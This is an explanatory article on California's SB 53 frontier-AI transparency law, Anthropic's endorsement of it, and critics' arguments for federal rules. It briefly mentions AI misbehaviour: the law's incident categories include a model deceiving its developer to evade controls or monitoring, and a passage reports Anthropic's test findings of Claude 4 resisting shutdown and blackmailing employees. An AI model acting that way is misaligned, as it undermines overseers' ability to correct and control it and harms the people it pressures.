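# Anthropic's Endorsement of California's SB 53 and the Case for State Transparency Rules on Frontier AI

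## What does SB 53 require, and how did it become law?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, although it would have preferred a federal standard, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. California was the first state to enact a statute specifically on frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

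### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 53 was the second attempt by Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, to regulate frontier AI. His first, SB 1047, was a much stricter bill that passed the Legislature in 2024. It covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down before they began training a model. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and they could not have released it if that risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set the auditing standards. Operators of large computing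 clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a model that only just met the $100 million test, the maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the state attorney general could also have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

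Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, on 29 September 2024. His veto message objected that the bill regulated models according to their cost and computing power (Newsom, 2024). He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored where a system was used and would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". But he disagreed with people who saw no problem, and he thought a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

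### "Trust but verify"

Newsom had by then asked three experts for a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". The principles are roughly that the state should draw on what the industry knows, require companies to publish information about their systems, and make sure outsiders can check it.

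The motto rests on the argument that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" about key matters across the industry, and they cited tobacco companies as an example of what can happen when firms keep their risk research private. They proposed public disclosure, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. They took no position on any particular bill.

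Through the spring of 2025, SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. In July, a few weeks after the final report, Wiener rewrote the bill as a transparency act. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* covered the change at the time.

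### Which companies and which risks

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which keeps SB 1047's computing threshold but drops its cost test. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and the heaviest duties fall on large developers.

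The revenue test is in tension with the expert report. The working group had cautioned against ordinary company-level thresholds because small firms can build influential and risky models, and it gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Business groups quoted that passage to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In the law's opening findings, the Legislature explained that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it acknowledged that their models might later need further legislation.

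Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which has two halves. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to large-scale harm, meaning either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. And that harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

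- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a model that slowly puts thousands of people out of work, however large the loss. It also does not cover a fall in a company's share price, because lost equity value does not count as property damage. The law further excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

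### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company would judge a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its incident response plans. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

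SB 53 requires each large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards in that framework, and choosing loose ones does not in itself break the law. A large developer that quietly drops a published safety commitment now risks a lawsuit from the attorney general, whereas before 2026 it risked mainly embarrassment.

The second document is the transparency report, which developers must publish no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must list its website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement and the other steps they took under their framework. Developers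 can include all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, instead of writing a separate report.

Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

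### What developers must tell the state

Companies often use a new model internally for some time before release, and a transparency report comes too late to reveal any danger in that period. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set out in writing. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

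All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident, and the differences in wording matter a good deal:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
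- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

So if thieves copied the full weights of a frontier model, the developer would have to report it to the state under the first heading only if someone died or was injured as a result. Loss of control also has to cause death or injury before it must be reported under its heading. Deception is the only heading that requires no harm, but the developer has to judge whether the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report incidents, though the office doesn't have to review those reports. From 2027, the office must produce an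 annual summary with the companies' names removed.

### Whistleblowers, false statements and penalties

The whistleblower chapter protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not prevent these employees from reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous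 internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

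SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

For example, two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model above 10^26 operations, and neither has affiliates. Alder had revenue of $600 million last year, and Birch had $400 million.

| Under SB 53 | Alder ($600 million) | Birch ($400 million) |
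|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Yes | No |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against covered employees | Yes | Yes |
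| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Yes | No |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million | Yes | No |

The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.17% of Alder's annual revenue, or about fifteen hours' worth. The percentage is smaller for bigger companies, and it is always below 0.2% because every large developer has more than $500 million in revenue. Penalties for several violations would add up, though SB 53 has no rule for counting violations when a failure lasts for weeks. Birch has duties under the law but faces no civil penalty for breaching them, although an employee who suffered retaliation could still sue. If a firm with $200 million in revenue bought Birch, their combined revenue would make Birch a large developer, like Alder, the following year.

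### What the late amendments changed

The bill was stricter in July 2025 than in its final form. The California Legislature's (2025) floor analysis lists thirteen changes. The Assembly committee attributed them to "opposition concerns," and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes them to tech industry lobbying.

The Legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The old maximum for one violation would have been about 1.7% of Alder's revenue. The Legislature also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, which moved a company like Birch out of the group with more requirements. An earlier version would have required public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models, but the final text requires confidential summaries instead. The Legislature narrowed certain kinds of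 incident to those that cause harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and added the good-faith exemption for false statements. It also took away the attorney general's power to update by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the Legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

The amendments also removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. This change weakened the "verify" half of the motto the most. Bommasani and colleagues had called "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" key instruments of transparency. SB 53's findings repeat that sentence almost word for word but omit third-party evaluations. A large developer still has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but it could apparently comply by saying it uses none. In September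 2026, Newsom signed separate laws on AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported.

The last changes came on 5 September 2025, so the bill Anthropic endorsed three days later was the narrowed version. Some descriptions still in circulation are based on earlier drafts and are wrong about the final text. Even the analysis that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) prepared for the final vote includes a statement from Wiener's office that incident reports go to the attorney general, and the Future of Privacy Forum lists contractors among the people the law protects.

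### Room for a federal standard

Like any state law, SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it. Even where federal law does not preempt it, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an accepted substitute for SB 53's incident reporting rules. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and it must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require that reports be sent to California.

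To use this route, a developer declares its intent to the office. Meeting the federal standard then counts as meeting the state one, and failing to meet the federal standard violates SB 53. Because guidance documents qualify, a developer could make voluntary federal advice legally binding on itself. If the federal standard later becomes weaker than California's, the office must withdraw the designation.

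This clause applies only to incident reporting. A developer that reported every incident to the federal government would still have to produce the framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk that California requires. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the clause might lead to a national standard for incident reporting.

### The votes and the signing

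The Senate first passed SB 53 on 28 May 2025 by 37 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill did not yet include the transparency duties, so that vote is weak evidence of support for the present law. The Assembly passed the final version on 12 September by 59 to 7, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) includes a statement from the working group's three leaders that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Newsom had plainly conceded one point. His first objection in 2024 was to regulating models by the computing power used to train them, and SB 53 does so at the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Unlike SB 1047,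 however, it does not require companies above that threshold to build shutdown switches or undergo audits, and it does not ban them from releasing risky models.

Newsom (2025) explained in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* that the expert report had given the state "a roadmap" for balancing innovation with public safety, and that California could offer a blueprint to others while the country had no comprehensive federal AI policy. He presented the law as a way to protect Californians now and press Washington to act. He also asked the Legislature to align state law with any future national standards that match or exceed SB 53, so that companies do not face duplicate or conflicting rules, but to do so without lowering the bar SB 53 had set.

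## Why did Anthropic endorse the bill?

SB 53 would bind Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic announced its support for the bill four days before the Assembly voted on it. KQED (2025) reported on the day of the announcement that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, which large business and tech groups still opposed.

### The argument

In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) gave reasons that fit together roughly like this:

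1. Powerful AI is advancing faster than Washington can agree on rules. A federal standard would be better than a patchwork of differing state rules, but a state law now is better than waiting.
2. As models become more powerful, companies could have growing reasons to cut back their safety work and disclosure in order to compete.
3. If the law makes every large developer disclose, no company gains an edge by refusing.
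4. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already do much of what the bill requires, so large companies can evidently manage it.
5. Startups and smaller companies are exempt, so the bill spares firms that are less likely to build powerful models.

Anthropic's reasons for wanting a law were about competition, and it backed a state law because of the point about Washington. Two months earlier, in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic had argued for a law even though the leading companies already published this material. Those disclosures were voluntary, it said, and a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing them as models became more powerful.

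### Does competition push companies to disclose less?

Suppose two invented companies, Cedar and Rowan, both count as large developers and are about to release rival models. Each expects a $100 million profit. Testing a model for catastrophic risks and publishing the results costs $10 million. If only one company does this, the other releases its model sooner and takes $20 million of profit from the company that tested.

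| Profit in $ millions | Rowan discloses | Rowan stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar discloses | Cedar 90, Rowan 90 | Cedar 70, Rowan 120 |
| Cedar stays quiet | Cedar 120, Rowan 70 | Cedar 100, Rowan 100 |

Cedar and Rowan each earn $30 million more by staying quiet, whatever the other does. If Cedar's managers disclose anyway because they think it is right, and Rowan stays quiet, Cedar earns $70 million to Rowan's $120 million, and the managers will have trouble explaining this to investors. If the law requires both companies to disclose and both obey, each earns $90 million and neither loses ground to the other.

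But Rowan could still break the law. Staying quiet would gain it $30 million, so the law deters Rowan only if Rowan expects a breach to cost more than that. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if Rowan were certain to pay that once, it would make $119 million by staying quiet, compared with $90 million by obeying the law. Bad publicity, lost customers or penalties for further violations would have to cost it more than another $29 million. And if the attorney general detected only half of all breaches, getting caught would have to cost more than $60 million in total.

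Real companies may be even harder to deter with fines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the company's revenue was running at $7 billion a year by October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 75 minutes.

The example also treats disclosure as a yes-or-no choice. Under SB 53 each developer writes its own frontier AI framework, so Rowan could publish a vague one, comply cheaply and keep much of its advantage.

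Finally, the example assumes that disclosure loses business, but Anthropic's own experience casts doubt on this. Amodei told KQED that the company had tested its models and published troubling results, such as Claude 4 resisting shutdown and blackmailing employees, while growing fast and making a profit. In the endorsement, Anthropic also wrote that its rivals had adopted similar practices "while vigorously competing at the frontier". As of September 2025, competition had apparently not stopped the leading companies from disclosing. Anthropic's claim about the future is plausible, but the endorsement did little to prove it and named no company that had cut back on disclosure.

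### What Anthropic wanted improved

Anthropic called SB 53 "a strong regulatory foundation" and asked for three improvements.

Anthropic's first concern was which models the law covers. It accepted the threshold of 10^26 training operations as a starting point, but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. It did not name a replacement in the endorsement, though in its July proposal it had suggested combining computing power with cost, performance in evaluations, revenue and research spending.

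Anthropic also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and safeguards. This would make it harder for a company like Rowan to comply by publishing a vague document.

Anthropic's last request was that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology changes, but the Legislature had just removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers.

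### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Anthropic had been much less supportive of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill unless legislators amended it. Its main objection was to what it called pre-harm enforcement, under which the state could sue a company over inadequate safety plans before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, so the state might well enforce the wrong ones. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, but they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

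Anthropic proposed instead that companies be required to publish a safety plan, but that the state not dictate what was in it. Before any harm occurred, enforcement would mostly concern whether companies published their plans, followed them and were honest about them. If a catastrophe happened and a deficient plan had materially contributed to it, the company would share liability.

SB 53 resembles much of Anthropic's earlier requests, down to several details. Anthropic had asked legislators to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, to remove contractors from the whistleblower rules, and to have companies publish redacted plans and keep a copy for five years. The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic caused these provisions, since other companies were also lobbying.

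However, SB 53 has no equivalent of the liability rule, which Anthropic had called "the core of the proposal". By the time Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August 2024, legislators had adopted many of the company's amendments, and Anthropic (2024) thought SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Amodei warned in the same letter that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk little more than public disapproval. He therefore listed incentives to make the plans effective as one of three essential elements of any framework. SB 53 requires a company to follow its plan but doesn't penalize it for a weak one. The letter is therefore one of the better criticisms of the bill Anthropic endorsed a year later, and liability was not among the improvements the company asked for in 2025.

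Amodei's doubts about Congress also date from this letter. He accepted that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but he did not expect Congress to act in time. He thought serious misuse could be possible in as little as one to three years.

In June 2025 the Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei opposed it in a New York Times op-ed, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported. He understood the worry about a patchwork of state laws, but he objected that the ban would prevent states from acting but provide no national plan. According to Quartz, he wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard instead. Anthropic's July proposal set out such a standard that could apply at the federal, state or international level.

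### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic repeated its preference for a federal framework in December 2025, when it described how it would comply with SB 53. It also continued to back state bills. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* credited the company with helping to pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic also supported a Massachusetts bill that OpenAI objected to, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

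Anthropic has therefore helped add to the patchwork of state rules it dislikes, though the rules are fairly similar so far. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites the bills in all four of these states and one in Michigan.

In his essay, Amodei also explained why Anthropic had first settled for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules could easily have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Transparency would produce evidence for better-targeted laws later. By mid-2026 he thought it was time for those laws. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He now wanted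 regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models.

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework, which takes up all three of the improvements it had requested for SB 53:

| Request in September 2025 | Proposal in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better coverage than the 10^26 threshold | A threshold of 10^25, with a possible later test based on capabilities |
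| More detail on tests and safeguards | Public risk reports at least every six months, reviewed by an independent evaluator |
| Power to update the rules | Annual review of coverage by a government agency, possibly with wider rulemaking powers |

The last row differs considerably from Anthropic's position in 2024. In its first letter on SB 1047, Anthropic wanted to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the threshold but not lower it, which would have reduced the number of models covered.

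Anthropic also set firm conditions for federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that President Trump was urging Congress to override state AI rules. Anthropic argued that Congress should not do so unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Even then, it said, preemption should apply only to the specific safety functions that the federal law covered, and complying with federal rules should not protect a company from liability under state law. In 2025 Anthropic had mostly argued that a state law was acceptable while Congress did nothing, but by 2026 it was arguing that a weak federal law would not justify giving up state laws.

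In its summary of the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic wrote that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". This is consistent with the case for SB 53, which Anthropic had always presented as a first step. But it means that Anthropic, the law's most prominent corporate supporter, considered the law inadequate less than six months after it took effect.

### The regulatory capture charge

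On the day of the endorsement, Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to "even just be accused of stifling competition". Five weeks later, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, made that accusation, writing on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

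Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control over its regulator. Sacks applies the term differently, alleging that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that it can easily meet but startups and open-source developers cannot.

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post Sacks was answering, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In a long reply on 21 October, Amodei repeated that Anthropic preferred a federal standard and had backed SB 53 only because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He said that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that the company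 had supported the $500 million revenue exemption and "proposed an early version of it".

The exemption is good evidence against the claim that SB 53 hurts startups. Amodei overstated the exemption when he described the law as applying only to the very largest companies, because smaller frontier developers have some duties too. But very few startups train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the duties for those that do are light.

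Amodei's point about the early version helps his case less. In July 2025 Anthropic suggested a cutoff of around $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, which would have exempted fewer companies than the final law does. The exemption also doesn't help large rivals, and Sacks objected to state regulation in general, not only SB 53.

Because SB 53 matched Anthropic's existing practice, the company's endorsement would look the same whether it cared about safety, profit or both. A company that already does what a law requires can gain when its rivals have to comply. In the example above, if Cedar already discloses and the law forces Rowan to disclose too, Cedar's profit rises from $70 million to $90 million and Rowan's falls from $120 million to $90 million. However, Anthropic's closest rivals had similar practices, so it stood to gain little against them.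 Any advantage would have been over large developers that disclosed less.

Anthropic's positions on costlier rules are a better test of its motives. In 2026 it opposed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability, and one of its lobbyists called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Gizmodo. A company that only wanted comfortable rules would presumably have supported the bill. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would also subject it to outside evaluators and to penalties that rise with global revenue. Its support for Illinois's SB 315 is weaker evidence, because OpenAI endorsed that bill too, and Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took the two endorsements as a sign that the companies did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

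Sacks renewed the charge in August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). The investor Gavin Baker had criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed down frontier companies and favoured smaller competitors. Sacks then warned that an AI regulator would work like a "DMV", the American driver-licensing office known for its queues, with models waiting for approval while China pressed ahead. Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite extensive regulation, but conceded that big chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison is loose, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

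The DMV objection does not apply to SB 53, which requires no approval before release. It is a stronger objection to Anthropic's 2026 proposals, because a regulator that can block models can also delay them, and rich companies can withstand delays better than poor ones. The June framework limits this danger for small firms by covering only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending.

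In October 2026, Anthropic's leaked AI bill drew a backlash that put the company on the defensive, Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. Amodei said in December that staff had turned the framework into federal legislative text after some congressional offices asked for it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He described the text as something short of a formal bill, admitted that the team had gone beyond its task, and said he had not read it.

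## Why did others want federal rules instead?

Large business and tech groups opposed SB 53, but several of the best-known objections to California's AI laws were not about that bill. The veto letter from eight Democratic members of Congress that appears in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) was about SB 1047. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, requested a veto of a broad Connecticut AI law in May 2026 and argues for federal preemption in general. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz criticised laws in California, New York and Colorado without mentioning SB 53, and OpenAI did not name the bill when it wrote to Newsom.

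Between them, these critics made four arguments that could apply to SB 53: that differing state rules cost too much, that states lack security expertise, that the Constitution limits state control of national markets, and that state rules help China.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the governor on 11 August 2025, a month after Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not ask for a veto. He asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with its requirements if they did either of two things:

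- sign a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI
- enter into "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency.

OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code, and it had already committed to testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Lehane's proposal would therefore have required OpenAI to do little or nothing more for California.

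The Code is demanding on paper, although companies sign it voluntarily to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current US state law. The Code also calls for outside evaluations, with some exceptions, whereas SB 53 leaves them optional.

The problem with Lehane's request is that California would have rewarded companies for signing the Code, so a company that signed it and then broke it would apparently still have counted as compliant. SB 53's own clause on federal equivalents covers only incident reporting, but under it a company that breaks the federal standard also breaks state law.

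*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a Substack post by nomadsvagabonds, accuses OpenAI of confusing harmonization with substitution. Harmonization would align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork while California kept its power to enforce, which it would give up under substitution. The post also points out that the Code mostly has companies give information to regulators and customers, with public disclosure optional, while SB 53 makes them publish their safety plans. It misquotes Lehane in several places, but these points don't depend on the quotations.

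The same writer thought federal testing agreements were an even worse substitute. They are voluntary, California cannot enforce them, they focus on national security, and their results may be classified. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. If California had accepted Lehane's proposal, all five companies could have met the state's requirements without publishing a safety plan.

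### The cost of a patchwork

Lehane mainly objected to duplication and inconsistency. OpenAI had raised a similar complaint with the White House in March 2025, when it asked for relief from 781 pending state bills in exchange for voluntarily sharing data with the federal government. Oliver Roberts, the lawyer who wrote the Bloomberg Government piece, warned that companies could have to meet 50 different safety standards and report to 50 agencies.

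Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported CCIA's estimate that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers every kind of state AI law, so it gives very little indication of the cost of SB 53.

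Counts of bills also exaggerate the problem. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them, about 12%.

The best reply is that state rules on frontier models have turned out to be fairly similar. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in *The State of State AI Law* that the states could create the feared patchwork if their approaches differed dramatically, or lay the groundwork for a common standard if they converged. A year later, CSIS found that all the frontier bills it compared required developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. One reason may be that Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given lawmakers their views on nearly all of these rules.

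Where the rules differ, a company can often comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California normally gives them 15 days, so a developer that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

But this means that the strictest state sets the rule for everyone. Roberts objected that California could in effect dictate AI policy to the rest of the country, and convergence does not answer that objection, which is about who should decide rather than cost. The argument that a patchwork of state laws raises costs is weak so far for frontier safety laws, but stronger for state AI laws as a whole, which cover everything from hiring software to chatbots.

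### Security expertise

Lehane also argued that federal and European bodies could carry out safety reviews "that a state simply cannot do". Some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. For instance, testers may need classified information to find out whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon.

He was right about this, and nomadsvagabonds conceded that California should not test models against classified threats. But SB 53 leaves the testing to companies. The state requires them to publish their plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, none of which needs a security clearance.

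The objection has some force against the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. The public never sees these summaries, so they are useful only if someone in the office can recognise a worrying one. A federal agency with its own testers would probably be better at that. This is a good argument for sharing the summaries with federal experts, but not for doing without them.

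### The Commerce Clause

Andreessen Horowitz made the constitutional argument in September 2025. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even when Congress has done nothing. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, apply it roughly as follows:

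1. Under a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Some courts also strike down state laws that control business conducted entirely elsewhere. In 2025 a federal appeals court did this to a Minnesota law on insulin prices.
2. State AI laws reach far beyond the state. They can make a company in Seattle or Austin disclose work that it did there, and they can cover a developer whose model somebody else brings into the state.
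3. The costs are high, especially for startups without lawyers or policy staff.
4. The benefits are doubtful because the laws mostly require paperwork. A malicious developer could do all the paperwork and still release something harmful.
5. Developers can't easily escape. They can't reliably keep a model out of one state, particularly an open-source model, or write a safety plan that applies only there. Many offer their models free, so they have no price to raise.
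6. The burden may therefore be excessive. States should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, and leave the development of models to Congress.

Their targets were AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, New York's RAISE Act and a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

The best legal reply comes from a case that Perault and Ramaswamy themselves discuss, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, and most of the farmers affected were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban. It found that compliance costs were not enough to invalidate the law when farmers could pass some of them on to customers. Farmers could also follow California's rule everywhere, set aside part of their production for California, or stop selling there. Four justices dissented, citing a price increase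 of 9.2% and total costs of $290 million to $348 million.

SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, which can absorb the cost of a safety document or spread it over many customers, so the arguments about startups mostly don't apply. If Anthropic was right that the leading developers already did much of what the bill required, the extra cost is probably far lower than the cost of rebuilding pig farms. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are all based in California, so the state is largely regulating its own companies.

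Perault and Ramaswamy still have a point about escape, since a developer can't publish a framework for California alone. But it can follow California's rule everywhere, which was one of the options the Court gave the farmers. Perault and Ramaswamy also have a point about benefits, because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safeguards, and a judge who thought the resulting documents were worthless would see little benefit to weigh against even a small burden.

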